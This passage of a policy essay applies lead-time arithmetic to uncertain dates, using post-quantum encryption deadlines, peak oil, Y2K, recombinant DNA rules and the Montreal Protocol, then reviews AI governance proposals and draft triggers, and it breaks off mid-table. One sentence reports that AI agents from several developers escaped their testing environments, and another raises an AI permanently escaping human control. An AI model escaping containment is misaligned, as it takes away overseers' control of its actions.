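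An adviser can work out which arrival dates a government should be unwilling to ignore. Suppose that delaying a programme by a year saves *s* in interest and running costs, and that each year without protection after the technology arrives costs *h*. A year's delay adds one unprotected year if the technology is already there when the measure would have been ready. If *F* is the chance of that, the delay's expected cost is *F* × *h*, so waiting makes sense only while *F* is below *s*/*h*.

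If a year's delay saves $100 million and an unprotected year costs $2 billion, *s*/*h* is 5%, and the government should plan for the date by which the technology has a 5% chance of arriving. If an unprotected year costs only $400 million, it can plan for the 25% date. Planning for the median is right only when a year of protection is worth exactly twice what a year's delay saves, which will seldom be true of a serious danger. The calculation assumes that the harm continues year after year and that a late measure still helps. If all the harm happens at once when the technology arrives, the relevant probability is the chance that it arrives in the year the delay leaves unprotected.

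A measure can still be worth taking after its last safe date has passed. In Forethought's essay on broad timelines, Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact and that there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time. He used to think there was no time left to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

### Mosca's version for encryption

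Much of the encryption that protects websites, payments and government messages relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. RSA, a widely used method, depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its prime factors. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which calculates with the quantum states of particles or circuits, could do this quickly if it were large and reliable enough. No such machine is known to exist. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum to American agencies, says that one may appear "in the coming decade".

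A spy can record encrypted messages now and read them when the machine arrives, so a secret can be lost years before anyone is able to decrypt it. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, added this to the lead-time rule. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists. Some secrets are at risk if

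*x* + *y* > *z*

For example, a health ministry might have records that must stay secret for ten years and systems that will take five years to replace. If it starts at the end of 2026, it will send its last records under the old encryption at the end of 2031, and those must stay secret until the end of 2041. If a machine that can break the old encryption arrives at the end of 2036, it would expose five years of records, since *x* + *y* is 15 and *z* is 10. To be safe, the ministry would have had to start by the end of 2021. Starting late still helps, because spies can't collect records sent under the new encryption and use the machine to decrypt them later.

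Digital signatures prove that a message or software update is genuine. Nobody can forge one until the machine exists, so *x* is usually zero for them, and a ministry that can replace its signatures in five years could wait until 2031. This is a good reason for governments to replace the encryption of secrets first. The exception is equipment such as satellites and industrial controllers, which may rely on a built-in signature key for twenty years.

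### What the quantum experts expect

The longest-running survey on *z* comes from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that studies financial risk, and Mosca's company, evolutionQ. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely it was that someone would build a quantum computer able to break a standard RSA key within a day. On average, the experts put the chance at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen.

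The experts disagree much more than those ranges suggest. Respondents chose from broad categories, one of which covers everything from 30% to 70%, and the two ends of each range come from reading the categories pessimistically or optimistically. Ivezic (2026), in a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, reports that 13 of the 26 put the ten-year chance at about 50% or more, and six of those put it above 70%. Only 19 put it above 5%, so the other seven thought the machine very unlikely by then.

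A year earlier the ten-year range was about 19–34% (Mosca and Piani, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). Part of the rise may be chance, because respondents had fallen from 32 to 26 and two or three people changing category can move the average noticeably. None of the 26 was based in China. The survey's organisers also have a commercial interest in the result, since evolutionQ sells quantum-safe products, as it declares in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024). Ivezic, who runs a consulting firm in the same business, thinks the survey is too small and too slow to follow the field.

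Ivezic prefers to track how large a quantum computer would have to be to break RSA. In 2019 the leading estimate was 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In May 2025 the researcher Craig Gidney brought this below one million, and a 2026 design brought it below 100,000 on aggressive assumptions. Google's Willow chip, whose error correction impressed the experts, has 105 qubits. On these figures, the gap between Willow and the required machine has shrunk from a factor of about 190,000 to about 1,000, almost entirely because people found more efficient methods, which tracking hardware alone would not have shown.

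Mosca's 2015 forecast is holding up reasonably well. He gave a quantum computer a one in seven chance of breaking RSA by 2026 and a one in two chance by 2031. Nobody has announced a machine that can do so, as he thought more likely than not for 2026.

### Deadlines that keep moving forward

The American standards agency, NIST, began looking for quantum-resistant encryption in 2016 and published its first standards in August 2024. In the meantime, President Biden set 2035 as the target date for federal systems, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. *Migrating to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Young, 2022) gave agencies their first instructions. In June 2025, President Trump ordered a list of product types that agencies should buy only in quantum-resistant form.

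A year later Trump brought the dates forward for the most sensitive systems. In the same order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), he also told officials to propose a rule that would bind contractors by the end of 2030. The official reason for the change was "the reality of the accelerating quantum industry", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

| | Most sensitive systems | The rest |
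|---|---|---|
| United States | End of 2030 for agreeing secret keys, end of 2031 for signatures | 2035 |
| Britain | End of 2030 | 2035 |
| European Union | End of 2030 | 2035, as far as feasible |
| Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare | 2029 | 2029 |

A June 2025 roadmap set the European dates and also asked member states to begin by the end of 2026. Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, counts 24 jurisdictions with such milestones and finds that regulators keep choosing earlier dates.

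Even the new American dates are late by Mosca's test. Suppose an agency meets the deadline exactly, and someone records the last messages it sends under the old encryption at the end of 2030. Messages that must stay secret for five years are safe only if no code-breaking machine exists by the end of 2035, and the surveyed experts put the chance of one by about then at 28–49%. For messages that must stay secret for ten years, the chance of exposure is 51–70%. The deadlines seem to be based more on how fast agencies can switch encryption than on how long messages must stay secret.

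Agencies are slow because most do not know where they use encryption. Vought gives them until 2027 to make inventories and plans, until 2028 to run pilots and move the first systems, and until the end of 2030 to move the remaining priority systems. Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that NIST warned these dates "leave little margin".

Progress so far is uneven. About 70% of British internet traffic already has quantum-resistant protection, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. That figure overstates the country's readiness, because a few browser makers and large websites can protect most traffic with an update, while old equipment in hospitals and power stations carries little traffic and is much harder to change. Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development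 Report*, reports that MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, found that vendors are shipping products for agreeing keys but lag on signatures.

At the start of December 2026 the danger to encryption grew in a way the survey had not covered. American agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption at once. Those operators already faced a 1 January deadline (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was real but kept its timetable. Outside experts found no evidence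 that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

Two days before the American announcement, Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the new standards. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the British agency said the attack posed no threat to the standards. But new encryption can fail. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had survived years of NIST's review, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. A government that had rushed to adopt SIKE would have made its secrets less safe, so governments applying the lead-time rule should also wait until there is sound encryption to install.

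### The quantum sceptics

Some researchers think a quantum computer able to break today's encryption is remote or impossible. The mathematician Gil Kalai argues that attempts to correct noise, the random errors that build up in quantum hardware, will always fail. In 2025 the computer scientists Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus pointed out that published records for quantum factoring used numbers chosen to be easy, and matched those records using a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog. Gutmann also complains that the migration to quantum-resistant encryption takes money and attention away from fixing the ordinary security holes that criminals exploit every day.

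The joke about the dog is fair to the factoring records, but small records are weak evidence about progress. Shor's method needs error correction before it can factor large numbers, so the records could stay trivial for years and then jump. Willow's error-corrected qubit lasted more than twice as long as the best physical qubit on the chip, which is evidence against Kalai's position. But one method of breaking RSA needs 1,730 error-corrected qubits working together, and preserving a single one is far short of that.

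Sceptics' strongest argument is the cost threshold from the previous section. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving federal systems, except national security ones, to quantum-resistant encryption would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years. If the chance of a code-breaking machine is only 5%, the migration has to prevent a loss of more than $142 billion to pay for itself, even if it works perfectly. If the chance is 28%, that loss falls to about $25 billion. Sceptics therefore have a reasonable case against rushing to replace systems that hold nothing sensitive. Their case is much weaker for systems that hold the identities of intelligence sources. It is also weaker where agencies can wait for equipment to wear out and then buy quantum-resistant replacements, as Vought tells them to do.

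Ollie Whitehouse, the British agency's chief technology officer, told Martin and other journalists that quantum computers "may never turn up", but that this was no defence for ignoring the deadlines. He is right that nobody can count on that outcome, but an unlikely threat does not justify every expense. An earlier warning about energy shows how expensive lead-time reasoning can become when the forecast behind it is weak.

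### The Hirsch report and peak oil

In February 2005 Robert Hirsch, Roger Bezdek and Robert Wendling completed *Peaking of World Oil Production*, a report for the US Department of Energy on "peak oil", the point at which world production reaches its maximum and begins to fall. They asked how long it would take to make up for the missing fuel with more efficient vehicles, oil from tar sands, liquid fuel made from coal, and similar measures. They did not try to settle when the peak would come.

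They compared three starting dates for a worldwide crash programme:

| Start of the programme | Result |
|---|---|
| When production peaks | A serious fuel shortage for more than twenty years |
| Ten years before the peak | A shortage lasting about ten years |
| Twenty years before the peak | A chance of avoiding a shortage |

The researchers collected forecasts that put the peak in oil production anywhere from 2006 to after 2025, and one economist, Michael Lynch, saw no sign of a peak. With a lead time of twenty years, governments should have started preparing in 1996 for a peak in 2016, and needed to start immediately even for a peak in 2025. The researchers acknowledged that acting too early could waste resources, but judged that acting late would be far worse.

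No government launched the crash programme. Oil prices rose to a record $147 a barrel in July 2008, and drillers in the United States learned to combine horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing to extract oil from shale and other dense rock. American crude production, which had been falling since 1970, rose from 5.5 million barrels a day in 2010 to 9.4 million in 2015 and above 13 million in 2024. By early 2016 oil cost less than $30 a barrel. Under the crash programme, dozens of coal-to-fuel plants would have opened around that time and lost money.

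The pessimists were partly right. The International Energy Agency later concluded that conventional crude oil, which excludes shale, had peaked in the second half of the 2000s. But they had underestimated how quickly high prices would bring in other supplies. There was already reason to doubt them in 2005, because M. King Hubbert, the geologist famous for predicting the American peak, had expected in 1974 that world production would peak around 1995.

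The paper's lead-time arithmetic was sound, but the forecast it relied on was weak. When a measure takes twenty years, the advice is to start now whether the forecast date is five years away or fifteen. People may then stop examining the forecast because it hardly seems to matter, even though billions of dollars depend on it. An adviser facing a long lead time should look harder at the evidence for the danger and ask whether anyone else will respond to it. Oil companies had a strong incentive to look for more oil as the price rose, but no one profits in the same way from protecting a ministry's old files.

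The quantum forecast rests on better evidence than the peak oil forecast did, because researchers can publish and check each reduction in the size of the machine required. The migration programme is also far smaller. Even so, if the machine is never built, the public in 2045 may see the migration much as it would have seen coal plants in 2016.

### The Year 2000 repairs

Experts disagreed about how much the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, would break, but everyone knew exactly when it would arrive. To save memory, programmers had for decades stored years as two digits, so many computers would read "00" as 1900. The lead-time rule was easy to apply. An agency that needed four years for repairs had to begin by the end of 1995. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions, began in 1989.

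Very little went wrong. Governments and firms worldwide had by then spent several hundred billion dollars, and people have argued ever since about whether the money prevented a disaster or none was ever coming. Countries that spent little offer the best comparison. The figures below are rough estimates from the time.

| Country | Spending | Per person | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $100 billion | $360 | Loss of some spy satellite data for a short time |
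| Australia | About A$12 billion | US$400 | Faulty bus ticket machines in two states |
| Italy | Much less, and mostly late | No good estimate | Telephone bills dated 1900 |
| Russia | About $200 million | Less than $2 | Nothing serious reported |

The American government had been worried enough to let non-essential embassy staff leave Russia before the new year. The economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the danger before 2000, argued afterwards that the comparison showed that most of the spending was unnecessary. He said many small firms and schools in rich countries had also done little and had no trouble. He thought they could have fixed most systems after a failure.

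Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte, defended the repairs in a 2017 lecture, saying that engineers had found and corrected faults that would have stopped important systems. Countries that prepared late also benefited from the work of those that prepared early, because they ran much of the same American software and received the corrected versions. Russia also depended less on computers. Some of the failures that still occurred were serious. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

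Both men are probably right about different parts of the spending. A bank or pension agency processes millions of dated records a day and could not have repaired everything at once in January 2000, but a school could have. Quiggin's evidence is strongest for schools and small firms, and Thomas's for large systems. The national comparison cannot separate the two because it combines them, and because the countries were not independent of one another.

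Many organisations produced better evidence by setting the clocks of unrepaired systems forward to the year 2000, which showed what the repairs were preventing. Few governments collected the results. An agency that replaces its encryption, or tests an AI model before release, could record the faults it finds and the harm each could have caused. Without that record, its successors will be unable to tell whether the work succeeded or wasted money.

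### Finding the starting date for an AI security upgrade

Suppose a government wants to rebuild the security of its computer systems before AGI exists, because a hostile state could use AGI to break in, or the AGI could do so itself. The American encryption programme gives a realistic lead time. Counting from Vought's memorandum in June 2026, agencies have four and a half years to move priority systems to new encryption and nine and a half years to move everything.

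The government could use Dario Amodei's January 2025 forecast, which runs to the end of 2027, as a developer's date. Ord notes that a month later Amodei said such AI would almost certainly come no later than 2030. The later dates are the lower quartile and median from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, both of which assume that AGI comes before 2100. Each date in the table refers to the end of that year.

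| Forecast used | Arrival | Latest start for priority systems | Latest start for all systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, most likely date | 2027 | Mid-2023 | Mid-2018 |
| Amodei, outer date | 2030 | Mid-2026 | Mid-2021 |
| Panel, lower quartile | 2039 | Mid-2035 | Mid-2030 |
| Panel, median | 2050 | Mid-2046 | Mid-2041 |

A minister who gives Amodei's outer date only a one-in-ten chance of being right has accepted roughly a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. By the earlier formula, that is enough to justify starting now rather than waiting until 2035 if the losses from an unprotected year would be at least ten times what a year's delay saves. They very likely would be for the systems that run a country's defences and tax collection.

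A minister who relies on the panel alone still should not simply wait for 2035. The panel's overall chance of AGI by 2039 is 20%, so 2039 is the right date to plan for only if an unprotected year costs five times what a year's delay saves. If it costs twenty times as much, the minister needs the date by which the panel sees a 5% chance of AGI. That date is earlier, and the institute's summary does not include it. An adviser commissioning a forecast should ask for the 5% and 10% dates as well as the median.

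The arrival of AGI may also be the wrong date to use for this measure. Attackers only need a system that is good at breaking into computers, not one that outperforms professionals in every occupation. AI companies' discoveries about current encryption suggest that some of this ability comes well before AGI. The adviser should ask forecasters when they expect that ability.

Help for people who lose their jobs to AI may not be needed until after AGI arrives, because firms need time to reorganise. If a new unemployment scheme takes three years to set up and large job losses could begin as early as the end of 2030, the government has until the end of 2027 to decide. It could spend 2027 drafting the law and finding out whether firms have begun to replace workers.

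## Choosing measures that can be changed later

A government that must act before it knows which experts are right can at least choose a measure it can change later. David Collingridge, who taught technology policy at Aston University, explained why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but knows too little about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol, which refineries and car makers depended on long before there was good evidence about exhaust fumes. Other writers now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

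Collingridge advised favoring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. The measures available to a government differ greatly in this respect.

| Measure | Example | What a wrong forecast costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Gather information** | Make developers report their safety tests | The cost of writing and reading the reports |
| **Build capacity** | Hire specialists and give them legal powers for an emergency | Their salaries, and the risk that a government misuses the powers |
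| **Restrict provisionally** | Ban some experiments until a review on a fixed date | Delayed benefits, and more if the ban outlives its purpose |
| **Commit fully** | Build a commercial plant, or vaccinate a whole population | Most of the cost, because nobody can undo it |

In its swine flu programme, the American government went straight to the measure in the last row, although it could have made the vaccine first and decided later whether to give it to people.

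Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous. If it is, it will soon cause $100 billion of damage unless the government restricts it. A permanent restriction would prevent the damage but cost $30 billion in lost benefits, which is more than the $20 billion expected cost of doing nothing. But suppose the government could restrict the technology for two years, at a cost of $5 billion, and find out in that time whether it is dangerous. It would continue the restriction only if the technology is dangerous, at a cost of another $25 billion. The expected cost is then $5 billion plus 20% of $25 billion, or $10 billion, which is half the expected cost of doing nothing.

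The case for a two-year restriction depends on the government lifting it if research finds no danger. If the government kept it in place half the time even then, the expected cost would rise by $10 billion (80% × 50% × $25 billion), and the restriction would be no better than doing nothing. The government would not need the restriction if research could show whether the technology was dangerous before any damage occurred.

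### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms, and to grow it in bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some worried that the bacteria might carry antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing genes out of the laboratory. The work needed only ordinary equipment, and many laboratories were in the middle of cities.

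In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that worried them most. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The following February about 140 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They recommended continuing the pause for the most dangerous experiments and allowing most others under precautions that matched the estimated risk.

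The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, based the guidelines it issued in June 1976 on these recommendations. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench (P1) to a sealed laboratory like those used for the deadliest viruses (P4). For riskier experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Because the guidelines were a condition of NIH funding and not a law, the agency could revise them on the advice of a standing committee without going to Congress.

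The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a public hearing on the evening the federal guidelines came out, according to Issues in Science and Technology. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. In February 1977 the city adopted an ordinance that went further than the federal guidelines, with a biohazards committee and regular inspections. Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry, and the article credits public participation with building the necessary trust. The industry might have grown there anyway because of Harvard and MIT, but the stricter rules did not drive it away.

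The evidence soon became more reassuring. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met and concluded that scientists could not accidentally turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. In a direct test, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them, and hardly any of the mice became infected. NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in 1980, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special containment. In 1982 the committee rejected a proposal to make the remaining rules voluntary.

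James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, had signed Berg's letter but later called the pause a mistake. No recombinant DNA experiment is known to have started an outbreak, and the guidelines did hinder useful work. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to take its experiment to a military laboratory in England to find P4 containment, and the attempt failed. But there is little evidence that the guidelines delayed medicine. Genentech and its partners produced human insulin in bacteria that year, using DNA they had made chemically, which the guidelines did not cover, and patients could buy it from 1982.

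The lack of accidents does not show that the 1974 decision was wrong, because nobody could have known then how the tests would turn out. The pause was also short, lasting seven months until Asilomar and just under two years until the guidelines. The 1976 rules for the standard strain were stricter than necessary, but this did little harm because NIH could loosen them. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in the late 1970s and passed none. If one had written the 1976 containment levels into law, they would probably have lasted much longer.

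The Asilomar organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. In the same decade the Soviet Union secretly began using genetic engineering to develop them. The careful review of laboratory accidents, which included studies of how *E. coli* behaves in mice, did nothing about that danger.

In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) suggests that the rules for genetic engineering could be a model for AI that is both dangerous and easy to obtain. AI that needs expensive hardware might suit controls more like those on nuclear technology. The comparison with genetic engineering has a weakness, because NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money, but the leading AI companies do not depend on public grants.

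### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle and useful in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these gases would drift up to the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Manufacturers disputed the theory, and the forecasts changed considerably. In 1979 America's National Research Council predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but in 1984 it predicted only 2–4%.

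In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third in spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and researchers did not yet agree on whether CFCs, air currents or changes in the sun had caused it. Research aircraft were still flying through it when 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Two weeks later the scientists running the flights announced early results that strongly implicated chlorine.

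The first cuts were a compromise. American negotiators had wanted to eliminate almost all CFCs, while the Europeans had started by offering little more than a cap. Under the Montreal Protocol, industrial countries would freeze their consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then reduce it to 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below it from mid-1998. Developing countries had ten more years. The step from 20% to 50% was provisional, because a two-thirds majority of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, could cancel it.

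The Montreal Protocol's review rules mattered more than its cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals. The parties had to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, and expert panels had to report on the science, technology and costs before each review. A two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals could then change the size and dates of the cuts for everyone, without further ratification by each country. Adding a new chemical still required ratification.

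| Meeting | Limit on the main CFCs in industrial countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 |

The industry changed its position during the same period. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had supported some international limit since 1986. As late as 4 March 1988, its chairman told senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone was also declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It also had a commercial reason, because its substitutes cost more than CFCs and would sell well only if limits applied to its competitors too. By the time governments met in London, DuPont stood to gain from stricter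 limits.

In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists calculated that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 if CFC use had kept growing without controls. The cuts agreed in 1987 were too weak to prevent serious damage, because chlorine would have continued to accumulate, but the reviews allowed governments to tighten them within five years. The rules on recombinant DNA, by contrast, began too strict and were later loosened. The people who wrote the first version of each set of rules did not need to know which way it would have to change.

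But changing a rule does not reverse the damage done before the change. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover only in the 2060s. For AI, a review every four years would also be too slow. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow more than a hundredfold between reviews. Governments also had an easier choice with CFCs, because a few companies made an identifiable product and could replace it.

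### Which AI policies depend on the date

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues sort AI policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Some are useful whether it comes in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technology. These include government expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only for certain dates, such as strict near-term safety requirements if it arrives early, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it arrives later. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state their assumptions about timing openly and to decide in advance what would make them reconsider.

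They also match each area of policy to the evidence that should prompt action:

| Area | What should prompt action |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | Tests that show a dangerous ability, before the system is on sale |
| Research, talent and infrastructure | Nothing in particular, since support should be continuous |
| Jobs and education | Measured effects on employment, wages and productivity |

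A caveat to the last row is that governments must set up systems for helping workers before they need them. If AI replaced many kinds of office work at once, retraining might not help because there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

This division of work is practical, but the middle row is less neutral than it looks, because public money for data centres and AI research may bring transformative AI forward. A government that fears its early arrival therefore has reason to be selective about what it supports. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the areas overlap and that one test result can both raise security concerns and change investment priorities.

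Sarma and colleagues also give examples of events that should make governments reconsider long timelines, such as an AI system completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Yet they warn against treating such events as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional examinations, beaten benchmarks meant to last for years and gained users at record speed, and no single milestone changed policy much. People argued about what each one meant, and the right response depended on circumstances that nobody had foreseen. Sarma and colleagues therefore prefer to use indicators for regular assessment.

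The history is a good reason to doubt that reaching a milestone is enough to make governments act. It is a weaker argument against triggers, because no government had tied a decision to any of those milestones beforehand. For example, no official was required to act within a set time after an AI passed a bar exam.

Indicators also need frequent updating. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported that AI models had limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in areas such as cybersecurity. Régis and colleagues note that by December, agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google had escaped their testing environments.

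### Radical optionality

The lawyers Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to prepare to regulate without yet regulating heavily. They call this strategy "radical optionality". Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
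3. A technology that powerful, with military uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight will take years.

If these arguments are right, a government should avoid heavy rules for now but quickly get the information, staff and legal powers it would need to act later. Developers would report safety information to a government office and publish whatever is not sensitive. Auditors would check whether companies follow their own safety plans, and the law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even if their employer has broken no law. Governments would also test models themselves, help companies guard against theft and pay enough to hire specialists. The burden on developers would be small. Under one reporting rule, which the US government proposed and later abandoned, about five companies would have had to send an email every few months.

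The strategy is "radical" because of its spending. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should accept almost any financial cost, since even a 5% chance of improving the most important transition in history would be worth far more than the money spent. This goes too far, because under the threshold rule a 5% chance of helping justifies a measure only if the help is large enough, and an office whose reports go unread would do little to reduce even the largest loss. Good AI specialists are also scarce, so staffing one programme may leave another short. But most of the measures on their list are cheap enough to justify without this argument.

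Winter and Bullock also show why the details of a law should be easy to update. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that applied only to AI models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base model apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the gap was smaller than it looks. The bill would not have covered DeepSeek's model, and changing the threshold would have required a new law. A regulator could have updated the definition much faster, but with less democratic control. The legislators probably included the fixed figure to reassure small companies that the rules would never apply to them.

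People who fear overregulation object that officials with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock admit they cannot rule this out, and rely on elected politicians to supervise the regulators. They leave broader emergency powers off their list because a government could use AI powers against its opponents. This limit is sensible, but it means that a government following their proposals might recognize a danger and still lack the authority to stop it.

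People who expect AGI soon have a different objection, that preparation alone does not protect anyone. Bullock (2026) concedes that anyone confident in the benefits of strict regulation will find the strategy insufficient, though better than the present situation. A reader who commented on Bullock's article raised the harder problem of deciding when a government should use the powers it has built up. Winter and Bullock mention "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, but do not draft one. Larsen (2026) similarly argues in *Plan A* that AI plans written to fit many futures are hard to judge because nobody has worked through their trade-offs in even one of them.

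### Resilience without a forecast

Some measures help whichever forecast proves right. Régis and colleagues describe a guide for policymakers, written with the support of the Montreal research institute Mila, that recommends reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads and keeping the ability to adapt. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records and practises working without its computers is safer against AI-assisted attacks, ordinary criminals and power cuts, so its managers can see the value of these precautions without knowing when to expect AGI.

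A government that invests in resilience depends less on precise forecasts, but it still needs rough probabilities. It cannot afford to protect every hospital, power station and bank to the same standard, so it has to judge which attacks are most likely and how much damage they would do. Resilience also works only for harms that a society can recover from. Backup copies of hospital records, for example, would be little help if an AI system permanently escaped human control.

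### Limits agreed in advance

All these proposals assume that governments will have time to react, but the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks they may not. It expects AI companies to build superintelligence, meaning systems smarter than humans in every way, within one to ten years. The group presents its scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation. In the scenario, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 that delays it until 2040.

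Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that if AI systems took over AI research, the world could go from nearly normal to dominated by superintelligence within a year or two. Even a competent government would struggle to respond that quickly, and one that waited for clear evidence would have to negotiate with a rival power during the crisis.

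Under the proposed deal, the two countries would track AI chips and move them into data centres that each side could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Both would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe, so that the ceiling could later be lifted.

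Alexander says the technology for monitoring the data centres would take one or two years to prepare. Under the lead-time rule, a government that wanted the option of a deal in 2029 would have to start preparing the technology by 2027 or 2028. For a minister who doubts the rest of the proposal, this preparation is the most useful part, because funding it does not commit anyone to a deal.

The full plan faces serious objections. Arms control agreements often collapse, and Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Either country could also hide some chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan does not delay longer. Critics who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement worried that researchers could discover a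 much more efficient method that runs on modest hardware. Defenders replied that the plan also slows research on methods, and that most such progress depends on a lot of computing power.

Winter and Bullock see no realistic chance of a treaty banning frontier AI development in the near future. They also argue that restrictions in democracies would leave the work to authoritarian states, but this argument is weaker against a plan that binds China too.

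A slowdown of this kind would still be extremely disruptive. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. The plan is meant to keep AI progress reversible, but a country could hardly go back once most of its people had lived for years without jobs, so a ceiling on the technology would not remove Collingridge's dilemma.

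*AI 2040* and radical optionality disagree mainly about how much warning governments will get. With several years, governments can build capacity first and decide on limits later, but with only a few months, they need to have drafted any limit beforehand and have the means to enforce it. A government that is unsure how much warning it will get can draft the limit now without bringing it into force, provided it also decides what would bring it into effect.

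### Writing a trigger that works

A usable trigger needs a quantity that someone can measure, a threshold, a person who must act, and a prepared response. The examples from Sarma and colleagues have at most the first two. "AI automates more than half of AI research" does not specify who measures the share, who tells the minister, or what the government does in response.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for an AGI programme under a single authority, recommends reports at regular intervals and whenever training reaches a new scale or tests find a worrying ability. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and a board of technical experts would have binding authority.

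The trigger below is for a country with a leading AI developer. It uses the same kind of estimate that METR made at Anthropic in October 2026.

| Part | What the rule says |
|---|---|
| **Measure** | Every three months, independent assessors estimate how fast each leading developer is improving its models, compared with March 2024 to October 2025. |
| **Threshold** | The central estimate for any developer is 3 or more, or a developer withholds the data. |
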